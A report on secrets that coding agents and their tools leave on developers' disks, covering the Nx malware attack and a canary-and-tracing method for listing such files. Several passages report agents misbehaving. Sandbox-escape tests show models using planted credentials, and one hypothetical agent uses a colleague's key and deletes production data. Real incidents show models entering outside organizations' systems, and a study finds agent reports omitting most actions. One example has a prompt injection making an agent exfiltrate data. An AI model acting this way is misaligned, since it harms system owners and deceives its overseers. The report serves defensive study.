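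The argument also doesn't cover the agent, which runs with the developer's access too. An agent trying to finish a task is unlikely to search another program's memory for a password, but it reads files all the time. If its own login fails and it finds a working key in an old script, it may use that key.

Accepting the risk is reasonable if a token expires within an hour and has no refresh token stored beside it. But a company can't judge the risk of an API key with no expiry date unless it knows which files hold the key and where the copies are.

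## What harm do unlogged files cause?

A working key in a file that strangers can read is exposed. It is stolen when somebody copies it, and the harm comes when somebody uses it. The 2,539 secrets that Apiiro found on GitHub are exposures. Apiiro could see that the secrets were available to copy but not whether anyone had copied them, so evidence of theft and damage has to come from actual incidents.

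### What the Nx attackers took

Nx is a free tool for building JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it to npm. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, reports that they had stolen Nx's publishing token by exploiting a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflows. The malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that an Nx extension for the VS Code editor installed them automatically for some developers.

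The packages contained a script that ran during installation. It searched the developer's machine for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to a new public repository in the developer's own GitHub account. The script uploaded them with GitHub's command-line tool, so it presumably used a login the tool had saved earlier.

According to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*, the script looked for GitHub tokens, npm keys, SSH private keys, environment variables, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration of AI tools. Many developers keep API keys for MCP servers in such configuration files.

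The security company StepSecurity called this the first known case of malware using developers' AI command-line tools. An AI tool can help a thief by recognizing secrets that fit no pattern, which is also why GitHub uses language models to find leaked passwords. But Strumpflohner says only that the script attempted to use these tools, and the script also searched the machine itself, so the attackers may have gained little from the AI tools.

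Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) reported the day after the attack that at least 1,400 people had one of the new repositories in their accounts. According to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package*, the security company Wiz examined the leaked data and found about 20,000 files, over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, and dozens of valid cloud credentials and npm tokens. These credential counts are stronger evidence than most of the figures for public settings files because they count credentials that worked.

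Safety reports that for about 48 hours from the evening of August 28, the attackers used some of the stolen tokens to log in to victims' GitHub accounts and make thousands of private repositories public. They also gave these repositories names beginning with "s1ngularity-repository", like the ones from the original theft. A later search for that name would therefore find both kinds, which may be why some reports mention 1,400 repositories and others thousands.

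Nx published its security advisory on August 27, over a day before this second wave, but many of the stolen tokens still worked. An eight-hour token stored without a refresh token would have expired long before then.

The Nx case shows that attackers steal secrets from developers' machines and do damage with them. It is weaker evidence about the files that agents create. The damage on August 28 came from GitHub tokens, which developers keep on their machines whether or not they use an agent. The script also targeted AI tool configuration, but these accounts don't trace any damage to a key from such a file. Transcripts, saved approvals and shell snapshots can also expose secrets on these machines, and the same kind of script could read them.

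A shell snapshot could also make such a theft worse. If a developer installs a package from an editor that never loaded the shell's startup file, the installation script may not inherit the API keys set in that file, but a Codex snapshot from that morning would contain them.

### When an agent uses a key it finds

An agent can also do damage with a leftover key that nobody has stolen. Suppose the agent working on the staging server finds that its login has expired. While searching the project for the cause, it opens an old deployment script that contains a colleague's key. The key works for both the staging server and the production database. The agent uses it, deletes production data that it mistakes for test data, and reports that the server is running again. The developer never gave the agent access to production, and the cloud provider's log attributes the deletion to the colleague.

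Anthropic has tested how often its models use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

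These percentages come from an evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). At that size, 3.1% is about 56 scenarios and 3.3% is about 59, so the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be chance. Mythos 5 had about 700, a difference too large to be easily explained by chance.

Anthropic has described a similar test, called Siren, in more detail. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, explain that it gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness, and that something outside the sandbox would help the model finish. A scenario works like this:

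1. The model starts in one of 26 weakened sandboxes, such as a container or a virtual machine, with an ordinary software or operations task.
2. Just outside is the bait, which can be a credential, a file or a simulated internet service.
3. The task may include some pressure, such as a deadline or an instruction to search thoroughly. It never tells the model that it may leave the sandbox.
4. Anthropic records whether the model tries to reach outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether any reasonable reading of the task would have allowed that use.

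All of this happens inside a second, hardened sandbox, so the model can't harm real systems (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). Every model gets the same set of more than 1,700 scenarios. The table shows the results of both tests side by side. "Misuse" means use that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

| Model | Used outside material (1,800 scenarios) | Reached outside in Siren | Misuse in Siren |
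|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | Not given | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not given | Not given | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 21% to 32% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 21% to 32% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 21% to 32% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

(The ranges cover all the newer models together, including Haiku 5.5.)

The newer models still look outside fairly often but seldom use what they find. Anthropic isn't sure why they improved, but 杨 reports that it suspects training on examples with boundaries helped.

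Anthropic put bait in every scenario, but most real tasks have none, so 3.1% is not the share of ordinary tasks in which an agent uses somebody else's key. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month, and that in one task out of 200 an agent gets stuck with a usable key in reach. At a rate of 3.1%, the agents would use a key they shouldn't in one or two of those 50 tasks each month, and at 39%, in about 20. The company can lower the number by choosing a better model and by leaving fewer keys around.

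The real rate could be lower than the tests suggest, because Anthropic ran the models in Siren without the safeguards that come with its products, such as auto mode. It could also be higher, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic raises this possibility for the newer models, according to *When an agent can escape*, a commentary by claudenews (2026).

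A bigger difference is that many agents on developers' laptops have no sandbox. In Siren, a model has to cross a boundary to get the bait, and a careful model can notice the boundary and stop. Without a sandbox, the agent may read the token in `~/.cloud/cache/4f1c.json` with the same permissions it uses for any other file. It is supposed to use that token for its own task, so any other use is wrong only because the developer didn't intend it.

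Siren's results suggest that the wording of the task strongly affects how often models reach outside. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed it by at most 6 points. Developers often grant broad authority and ask for a thorough search when something is broken, as in "You have full access, check everything and find out why staging is down."

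Instructions can also make models less likely to reach outside the sandbox. When Anthropic named the type of sandbox in the system prompt and added six rules, including "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given", the models reached outside 68% to 96% less often. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox helped too, probably because it gave the models an alternative to exploiting the weakness or giving up. With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Anthropic cautions that none of this replaces a properly configured sandbox.

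Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 also reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. Its engineers have also written about Claude models that "helpfully" escaped a sandbox. So it is well established that agents sometimes take access they weren't given. But the deleted production data in the example above is invented, and the tests measured how agents behaved with planted bait, not losses at a real company.

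### An investigation with a missing file

Unlogged files also keep investigators from working out what happened in an incident. In the first example, an agent runs `cloud login --profile staging`, and the login program saves an access token and a refresh token in its cache. Three weeks later, at 3:12 a.m., someone at an unknown network address lists the company's staging storage and downloads 40 files.

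The cloud provider's log entry contains the time, the address and the role, `staging-reader`, which fourteen developers use. It contains no reference to a file, a laptop or an agent. The access token is only a minute old because the intruder obtained it with a refresh token.

The investigators start with the provider's records. If these connect each new token to the original sign-in, the investigators can trace the tokens to one developer and a time three weeks ago, say 9:14:32. Otherwise, any of the fourteen developers could be the source.

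Next the investigators look up 9:14:32 in the harness log. With Claude Code's default settings, the log shows only that several agents were running shell commands then. If tool details were turned on, it also shows that one of the commands was the login. That is a good lead, but it depends on the clocks agreeing, because the two logs share no identifier. If the developer had typed the command in an ordinary terminal, the harness log would have no entry for it, and an unrelated agent command from the same second could mislead the investigators.

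They can trace events no further than the login, because no log shows the program writing the tokens to the cache file or somebody later copying them. The file's metadata doesn't help much. Many systems store when a program last read a file but not which program it was, and Linux often updates that time only about once a day. The developer's own tools also read the file whenever they use the cloud.

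| Question | Can they answer it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder do in the cloud? | Mostly | The provider's log, which may include individual downloads only if the company has turned that on |
| Whose login did the token come from? | Perhaps | Whether the provider's records connect a renewed token to the first sign-in |
| Did an agent run the login? | Perhaps | The harness log, with tool details on |
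| Which copy of the token did the intruder have? | No | A record of file reads, or of backups and uploads |
| When did the intruder get it, and how? | No | The same records |
| What else did the intruder take? | No | The same records, and a list of the secrets on the laptop |

Leaving the last question unanswered creates the most work. If the intruder found a single token in an old backup, the company needs to cancel only one login, but if a malicious package copied the developer's whole home folder, it needs to replace every secret on the laptop, including any in transcripts and saved approvals. If the investigators can't tell which of the fourteen developers lost the token, and each laptop holds 20 credentials, the safe response is to replace all 280.

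GitHub was right to take the repositories with the data stolen in the Nx attack offline, since anyone could read them. But a victim's repository was also the clearest sign of the theft and the best list of what the script had taken. The advisory in CIRCL's *MAL 2025 41440* tells users to check their account's log for such a repository, but warns that GitHub may already have deleted it and advises them to rotate their credentials to be safe. Some of those users probably replaced keys that nobody had stolen, and they had no good way to find out whether they had needed to.

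Strumpflohner says the attackers also removed evidence by deleting the branches and workflow records they had created in Nx's repository. Nx's developers reconstructed what had happened by working backwards from the stolen publishing token, with help from people outside the company.

Leftover files can help an investigation, too. CIRCL tells users to look for a particular file on their machines, and Strumpflohner advises them to check their shell startup files for a command that the malware may have added. If the script started an AI tool that kept its usual transcript, the transcript would show what the tool looked for and found. A developer who reacts to a theft by deleting everything under `~/.claude` may destroy the best record of it.

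A search can also miss records that exist. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

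That search missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

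This is a documented case of real harm going unnoticed in unexamined records, but it differs from the cache file in important ways. The models reached outside systems because of a misconfigured test environment, and the unexamined records were transcripts that Anthropic had kept, so it could still find the fourth incident. By contrast, Claude Code on a developer's laptop normally deletes its transcripts after 30 days, so a company looking in August for a January session would probably have only its central log.

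## How can these files be found and listed?

A company can find out by experiment which files its own agents leave behind. It runs the agents on a test machine that contains only fake secrets, records every file that any program writes, and looks for copies of the fakes. The files it wants to end up with are:

unaccounted files = files written − (files named in the log ∪ registered files)

The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and the minus sign removes the combined set from the files written. Registered files are those the company has listed, each with an owner and a deletion rule. The remaining files are the side-channel artifacts that nobody has taken responsibility for yet.

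The procedure has seven steps:

1. List every harness, command-line tool, MCP server and helper program that the agents use.
2. Start a disposable machine and plant a different canary secret (a unique fake) in each place where a real secret would be.
3. Run typical tasks, including some that go wrong.
4. Record file writes at the level of the operating system, and compare the disk before and after.
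5. Search all the written files for the canaries.
6. Subtract the files that the central log names and those already in the register.
7. Register each remaining file.

Suppose a team uses Claude Code on Linux laptops, along with the `cloud` tool from the earlier examples. The numbers for this team are invented.

### Programs and canaries

The team's list has nine programs: Claude Code, `git`, `npm`, `curl`, `cloud`, Python, two MCP servers, and a helper that supplies `git` with passwords. Helpers are easy to forget because nobody starts them directly. The list doesn't have to be complete, since the recording in step 4 will show any program the team left out.

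The team then sets up a virtual machine and plants seven canaries:

- a password in the project's `.env` file
- another password in a backup copy, `.env.bak`
- an API key in an environment variable
- a password in the source file `deploy.py`
- an npm token in npm's settings file
- an API key in the configuration of an MCP server
- a password that the tester will type into a prompt

Each canary is different, so any copy can be traced to its original. The list includes the backup copy because rules that hide secret files by name don't match endings such as `.bak` or `~`, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out. The paper also recommends setting one canary variable for each pattern of secret-sounding names, such as those ending in `_TOKEN`, and checking that none of these variables reaches the commands an agent runs.

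The team can't plant the tokens from a `cloud` login in advance, because the provider creates them during the login. Instead, the team uses a test account with no access to anything real and adds its tokens to the search list as the eighth canary as soon as the provider issues them.

A canary should look like a real secret. Chen and colleagues gave their fake keys the formats of well-known providers and added a unique marker for each skill they tested. A tool may reject a key in the wrong format, or a filter that would mask a real key may miss the fake one. Using only letters and digits for the random part also helps, since JSON files and web addresses leave those characters unchanged.

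Testers have to search the disk as well as the screen. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 attack tasks on copies of three agent platforms that held canary credentials, and checked nine places where a canary could appear. All three platforms masked credentials in known formats in the output users saw, but wrote them unmasked to a log file.

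### Running tasks that go wrong

The team picks four tasks. In the first, the agent checks the staging server and finishes normally. In the second, the cloud login fails. In the third, the tester kills Claude Code during a command, and in the fourth, the tester cancels the session halfway. Failures matter because they can prevent clean-up, and because error messages often include details that a successful run leaves out.

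The team runs each task three times, for 12 sessions. Before each session, it restores the virtual machine to the same snapshot, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) did for its attack tests, so that files from one session aren't counted in the next. Some files, such as old copies of a log or a configuration, appear only after days of use. To find these, the team also needs to leave a machine running for a week or two.

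Tasks need to be repeated because the model may choose different tools each time. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, warn that identical inputs may leave different traces. Chen and colleagues ran each skill three times under ordinary conditions and counted a leak only if it appeared at least twice. That threshold is sensible for deciding whether a skill is faulty but too strict for an inventory. If a file appears in a third of sessions, three sessions have a 70% chance of producing it at least once but only a 26% chance of producing it at least twice. The inventory should therefore include any file that appears even once.

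### Comparing the disk before and after

Gruber and Hilgert used this method on OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent that people run on their own machines. They installed it in a virtual machine and saved a disk image after each action, such as setup or a conversation. A program then compared consecutive images and listed the files that OpenClaw or the system had created, deleted, renamed or modified, or whose timestamps had changed. They then filtered out changes that the operating system makes regardless of OpenClaw.

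Most of what they found was in the hidden folder `~/.openclaw`, including API keys and login tokens, a bot token in the main configuration file, and older copies of that configuration. The running log was in `/tmp/openclaw`. OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old when its logger starts, so a tester who made the second image a few days later could miss older logs. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) used the same kind of comparison for Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs that run language models on a user's own computer.

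Comparing two images can reveal only files that existed when the images were made. If a script writes a token to a temporary file between the two images and deletes the file two seconds later, neither image will contain it.

Even frequent images can still miss short-lived files. If a file exists for L seconds and the team makes an image every T seconds, the chance of catching it is about L/T, so an image every minute would catch the two-second file one time in 30. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) measured the same effect on short-lived programs, using a monitor that checked at fixed intervals which programs were running. For a program that lasted about 16 milliseconds, the monitor caught it in 18 of 30 attempts when checking every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when checking every 500 milliseconds.

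Another approach is to compare files after every tool call. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a harness that does this and records the changes next to the command, so readers can see which call changed which file. *EPISTEME* argues that a command's text can't prove what the command did, since a Python script can write files without any word in the command showing that it does. The comparison would still miss a file that a single command both creates and deletes.

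### Tracing every write

Tracing catches short-lived files because the operating system reports each event as it happens. The main options are:

- **Linux audit:** An administrator sets a rule for a folder, and the system then records each time a program opens a file there for writing, along with the program and the user.
- **eBPF:** This lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), where they run whenever a chosen event occurs. They can discard irrelevant events immediately.
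- **Endpoint Security:** This is Apple's interface for security software on macOS. It reports when a program creates, changes, renames or deletes a file. Recent versions of macOS include a command, `eslogger`, that prints these events.
- **Sysmon:** Microsoft's free monitoring tool for Windows can record new files and keep a copy of those that programs delete.

The drawback is the number of records tracing produces. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) ran a trivial command 50,000 times under eAudit, an eBPF tracer, and got 4.1 million records, about 82 per command. Writing files also added the most tracing overhead. In a test that wrote 50,000 files, eAudit used 12% more processor time.

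When a tracer can't keep up, it drops events, which is worse for an inventory than running slowly. eAudit lost no events in these tests, while SPADE, which gets its events from Linux audit, lost between 91% and 99%. Linux audit may lose a smaller share in other conditions, because the tests were designed to produce events as fast as possible and SPADE does more with events than write a log. A team can check its own tracer as Houssel and colleagues did, by producing a known number of events and counting how many arrive. For example, the team could write 1,000 marker files during a busy session and look for them all in the trace.

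The tracer also has to follow the right programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* had to extend its eBPF monitor, which attached to only one process, to cover the programs that process started and all Docker commands. On a disposable machine, recording everything is simpler.

A trace normally includes a file's path but not its contents, so it can't show whether a deleted file held a canary. The team's tracer therefore copies each file when a program closes it. Another solution is to repeat the task with deletion blocked.

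Over the 12 sessions, the trace and the disk comparison together find 3,120 written files. The same path in two sessions counts as two files, and the team left out files that also change when the machine is idle. The trace has 3,108 of the files and the comparison has 2,880. Only the trace has the 240 files that programs deleted before the end of a session. Only the comparison has the 12 files written by an MCP server that was already running in the background, because the team's tracer followed just Claude Code and the programs it started.

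### How well does tracing work on agents?

Several groups have built tracers for agents, mostly to investigate attacks. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to read an agent's decrypted messages to and from its model while recording what the agent's programs do. It links the two by checking what started each program, which events closely followed a model's reply, and whether a filename in the reply also appears in an action. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent read the system's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced the 521 recorded events to 37 and identified the attack. An inventory could use the same links to find which request led to a file.

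AgentSight follows only the agent and the programs that descend from it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with the example of an agent that schedules a script to run an hour later. The script is started by the system's scheduler, which isn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight doesn't connect the script to the agent. AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes and passes the label on to any program that later opens the file. In the paper's test, it traced the delayed script back to the original request.

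*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) labels files in a similar way. In its test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program read it later. Langfuse, which logs what an agent application reports, recorded none of the later steps. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each setup. Such labels would be especially useful for a token cache, because they show which other programs read the file.

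| Tracer | What it follows | Added running time | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | The agent's messages, programs and files | 0.4% to 4.9% | Programs the agent didn't start |
| AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | The same | 1.7% to 4.5% | The same |
| AgentLoupe, tested by Bao and colleagues | Also later programs that open the agent's files | 4.5% to 8.0% | Nobody has measured how often it makes false links |
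| Agent-Warden, tested by Cui and colleagues | Programs and ordinary files | 0.2% to 3.5% | Some faster ways of writing files; labels disappear at restart |
| ExecWeave's portable monitor, tested by Wong and Chen | Programs at intervals; file changes without the writer's name | 62% to 409% | Short-lived programs |

ExecWeave's measured overhead is far higher than the others', but the monitors were tested on different workloads. The tests of AgentSight and AgentLoupe included real agent tasks, in which much of the time goes to waiting for the model, while Wong and Chen's workloads did little except write files and start programs. The 409% overhead comes from a job that normally takes a tenth of a second and took about half a second with the monitor, so much of the increase is probably start-up time.

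The small figures are also uncertain because Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with and without AgentSight, and Bao and colleagues ran theirs only five times. In one of Bao and colleagues' tests, a reduced version of AgentLoupe appeared to make the task slightly faster, which must be chance. Still, eBPF tracing probably slows an agent by less than about 10%, which hardly matters on a test machine. All the tests ran on Linux, so the slowdown on a Mac could be different.

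None of the tests counted leftover credential files. They show that a tracer can record an agent's file writes with reasonable overhead, but not that it records all of them. For instance, Agent-Warden misses memory-mapped writes, in which a program changes a file as if it were part of its own memory. A disk comparison would catch such a change if the file still existed at the end, so it makes sense to use both methods.

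### Searching for the canaries

Because the team knows exactly which strings it planted, it doesn't have to guess whether a piece of text is a secret. This avoids the main weakness of secret scanners, which missed many of the passwords in saved approvals. *SlotGuard* (2026) gives another example of a secret that scanners can miss, from a real agent transcript. An agent had listed the running programs, and the command used to start one of them contained `${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-` followed by the key itself. The shell uses this syntax to give a variable a default value. Scanners that look for simple assignments can easily miss it, but a search for the key itself would find it.

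| | Search for known values | Search for patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords with no fixed format | Found | Often missed |
| False alarms | Practically none | Many |
| Secrets that nobody planted | Missed | Found if they fit a pattern |
| Use on developers' own laptops | Requires a list of real secrets, which is itself dangerous | Possible without such a list |

A team therefore needs both canaries, which are better for learning where secrets go, and pattern searches, which are better for checking the laptops afterwards. A pattern search on the test machine can also find secrets created during a session, such as a password that the agent made up for a new database.

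A plain text search misses canaries that a program has encoded. The most common case is base64, which rewrites data using 64 ordinary characters. Programs use it when they send a username and password to a web server, and Docker uses it in its login file if there is no credential store. It converts three characters at a time into four, so the result depends on where the secret starts:

- `canary` becomes `Y2FuYXJ5`
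- `deploy:canary` becomes `ZGVwbG95OmNhbmFyeQ==`

The second string doesn't contain the first, so searching for `Y2FuYXJ5` would miss the password in an ordinary login header. The search tool has to either look for all three alignments or decode anything that looks like base64 and search the result. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) uses decoding to look for planted secrets in language model output. It also removes everything except letters and digits before searching, which catches secrets split by a line break.

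It decodes only once, which may not be enough for files. Docker's login file can hold a password in base64, and Kubernetes, a system for running containers, encodes the whole file again when storing it, so the password is encoded twice. The search should also unpack compressed files, read databases and check each layer of a container image. It can't find a canary in an encrypted file.

The team's search finds canaries in 51 of the 3,120 files. Three of these are log files from the background MCP server, and the search finds their canaries only after base64 decoding. All three come from the sessions with the failed login, in which the server logged each rejected request in full. If the team had tested only successful tasks, it would have concluded that this log was harmless.

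### Subtracting what the log accounts for

The team has turned on tool details, so the central log contains the paths of the 36 files that Claude Code wrote with its own tools. This count excludes paths that appear only in shell commands, because a command may have failed or written somewhere else.

The register isn't empty at the start. The team has already entered the folders where `npm` installs packages and `git` keeps old versions of the code, which account for 3,010 of the files. Four files are both in the log and in the register, so the calculation is:

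3,120 − (36 + 3,010 − 4) = 78 unaccounted files

Asking an agent which files it wrote is easy but unreliable, because agents leave out far too much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' own reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the reports mentioned only 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Agents may also be unaware of what they leave out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Where the agent's reaction was known, it had carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of cases. In 42% of these incident reports, some of the harm was outside the project folder, so an inventory has to cover the whole disk.

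The 78 files fall into eight kinds:

| Kind of file | Files | With a canary | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 12 | 12 | Both methods |
| Prompt history | 12 | 3 | Both |
| Shell snapshot | 12 | 0 | Trace; comparison found only 3 |
| Saved approvals | 9 | 6 | Both |
| `cloud` token cache | 9 | 9 | Both |
| Backups of edited files | 6 | 6 | Both |
| MCP server's log | 12 | 3 | Comparison only |
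| Temporary token file from a script | 6 | 6 | Trace; comparison found only 3 |

The comparison found three shell snapshots and three temporary token files, all from sessions in which the tester killed Claude Code. In the other sessions, Claude Code or the script had deleted their snapshots and token files.

Of the 51 files that contain a canary, 45 are among the 78 left after the subtraction. The other six are deployment scripts that the agent wrote with Claude Code's own tool, and each contains the password. The subtraction removes these scripts because they appear in the log, but being in the log doesn't make them any safer, so the team searches for canaries before subtracting anything.

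The register can hide files in the same way. If the team had entered the whole `.git` folder, it would also have excluded `.git/config`, which may contain a repository address with an access token. An entry should cover only the part of a folder that the team has examined.

### What goes into the register?

The team registers each kind of file rather than each copy, so 78 files become eight entries. Five of them might look like this:

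| File | Writer | Owner | Contents | Lifetime | Readers | Deletion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `~/.cloud/cache/*.json` | `cloud` | Cloud team | Access and refresh tokens | Until logout | `cloud`; any program the developer runs | Log out at the end of the day |
| Claude Code transcripts | Claude Code | Developer tools team | Anything the agent read | 30 days by default | Claude Code; any program the developer runs | Harness deletes them |
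| `.claude/settings.local.json` | Claude Code | Project lead | Approved commands, some with passwords | Until edited | Claude Code; anyone with a copy of the project | Review monthly |
| MCP server's log | MCP server | Developer tools team | Rejected requests with API keys | No limit | Every account on the machine | None yet |
| `/tmp/token.json` | Script written by the agent | Project lead | Access token | Seconds, or until restart after a crash | Every account on the machine | Script deletes it; fails after a crash |

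The lifetime column records how long the file exists. If the secret inside works for longer than that, the entry should include that too. The readers column should include the programs that can open the file as well as those that need it. The owner should be a team or a role, because a named person may leave. Shell snapshots get an entry even though none held a canary, because another developer might have an alias that contains a password.

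A deletion rule needs a separate test. Gruber and Hilgert found that when a user deletes a session in OpenClaw, the program removes it from the list of sessions but keeps the transcript, adding `.deleted.` and the time to its filename. A tester can catch this by deleting the session and searching the disk for the canary again.

The register can also include a standard label for each problem. The research organization MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of software weaknesses that many security teams and vendors already use. Three entries cover most of these files:

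- **CWE-312, cleartext storage of sensitive information:** The `cloud` token cache, the saved approvals and the backups of edited files belong here.
- **CWE-377, insecure temporary file:** This applies to `/tmp/token.json`, because the script uses a predictable name in a shared folder. A file that `mktemp` creates wouldn't qualify, although it may still store a secret in cleartext.
- **CWE-532, insertion of sensitive information into a log file:** The MCP server's log is the clearest case. Transcripts and prompt histories fit too, since they are records of a session.

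One file can have several labels. For example, `/tmp/token.json` also falls under CWE-312. Chen and colleagues started their classification from CWE-798, which covers credentials written into code, and CWE-200, which covers exposure of sensitive information in general. CWE-798 fits the password in `deploy.py`. CWE-200 would fit nearly everything in the register, so it does little to help whoever has to fix the problem.

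A vendor may dispute a CWE-312 label, because MITRE's description depends on whether someone outside the intended group could reach the stored data. The vendor could argue that nobody else can open a 0600 file on a single-user laptop. The file should stay in the register either way, because the team still has to know when it disappears.

### How many sessions are enough?

No number of sessions can prove that the list is complete, but a simple formula limits how much it is likely to be missing. Suppose a session has a probability p of producing a kind of file that isn't in the register. The probability that n independent sessions produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were so large that this probability fell below 5%, a clean result would be surprising. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately:

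p = 3/n

If n sessions produce no new kind of file, the team can be 95% confident that the true share of sessions that produce one is below about 3/n (the rule of three).

After registering its eight kinds of file, the team runs 30 more sessions and finds no new kinds. Unregistered kinds could still appear in as many as 10% of sessions, which is up to 20 a day if the developers run 200. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take 300 sessions with no new kinds, which is practical if the tests run automatically overnight.

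The rule of three also applies to Radware's check of 120 supposed false alarms, which turned up no real secrets. The rule gives an upper limit of 2.5%, while Radware gave about 3%. Radware probably used a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious and replaces the 3 in the formula with about 3.7.

The rule has two conditions that are easy to break. The team has to choose n beforehand, because stopping at the first long run of clean sessions makes the result look better than it is. The limit also applies only to the tasks and software versions the team tested, so three hundred sessions of checking a staging server don't show what happens when an agent publishes a package. Adding ten new tasks is usually more useful than repeating an old one a hundred times.

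### Other machines and later versions

Some files are on machines that the team's tracer doesn't cover. If the agent runs a command on a server over SSH, any files the command writes there are on that server, so the team has to trace and search it too. A remote MCP server is harder to inspect because it usually belongs to another company. As Wong and Chen note, a local monitor can record the call and the network connection but not what the server does with them. The team can search for canaries in its account with that service, and ask the operator what the server logs and how long it keeps the logs. If the server's software is public, the team can also run its own copy on the test machine.

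On Linux, containers share the host's kernel, so a tracer on the host can record what they write. Houssel and colleagues found that having the kernel report events from only one container added less processor time than recording everything and sorting it later (0.45% instead of 1.66% in a test that started many programs). On a Mac, Docker runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so Apple's Endpoint Security doesn't report their individual files, and the tracer has to run inside that machine. Many people set containers to delete themselves when they finish, so the team should turn this off during the test or save a copy of the container before it is deleted.

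Build servers often wipe the machine after each job, but a job can still save files to a shared cache, attach them to the result for download, and send its output to a log that the whole company can read. The team can replace the job's secrets with canaries, run the job, and search all three places for them. Many build services mask known secrets in the log but often miss base64 copies.

The register goes out of date when the software changes. Claude Code has moved its saved approvals from one folder to another, and a file that used to be harmless can start to contain secrets after an update. The register should therefore include each program's version, and the team should repeat the test when it updates a harness, installs an MCP server or changes what its log collects. Most of the work is automatic because the snapshot, canaries and tasks already exist. The test subtracts the register from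 the new list of files, and a person only has to check the files that remain. The test should still search the registered files for canaries, because the subtraction wouldn't show that an old file has new contents.

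## How can tools be kept from writing secrets at all?

A program can save a secret only if it receives one. The designs below differ mainly in how close secrets get to the agent. An environment filter removes some secrets from the environment a command inherits, while a credential broker keeps the secrets it handles outside the agent's sandbox. The stronger designs generally take more work to set up, and all of them still leave some kinds of file on disk.

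### Filtering environment variables

A command that an agent runs can inherit every API key in the developer's shell, and it may then print the keys or save them. Codex's `shell_environment_policy` setting limits what commands inherit. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, describes five steps:

1. `inherit` chooses the starting set: `all`, `core` (a few basics such as `PATH` and `HOME`) or `none`.
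2. A built-in filter removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in upper or lower case.
3. `exclude` removes variables whose names match the user's own patterns.
4. `include_only`, if the user has filled it in, removes everything that isn't on its list.
5. `set` adds variables with fixed values.

It is uncertain whether `set` or `include_only` is applied last. According to OpenAI's sample settings, `set` always takes precedence, but in the original code `include_only` ran last. In one of OpenAI's examples, `set` adds a variable called `MY_FLAG` while `include_only` lists only `PATH` and `HOME`, so `MY_FLAG` is kept if `set` runs last and removed if `include_only` does. Including the variable in both settings keeps it in either order.

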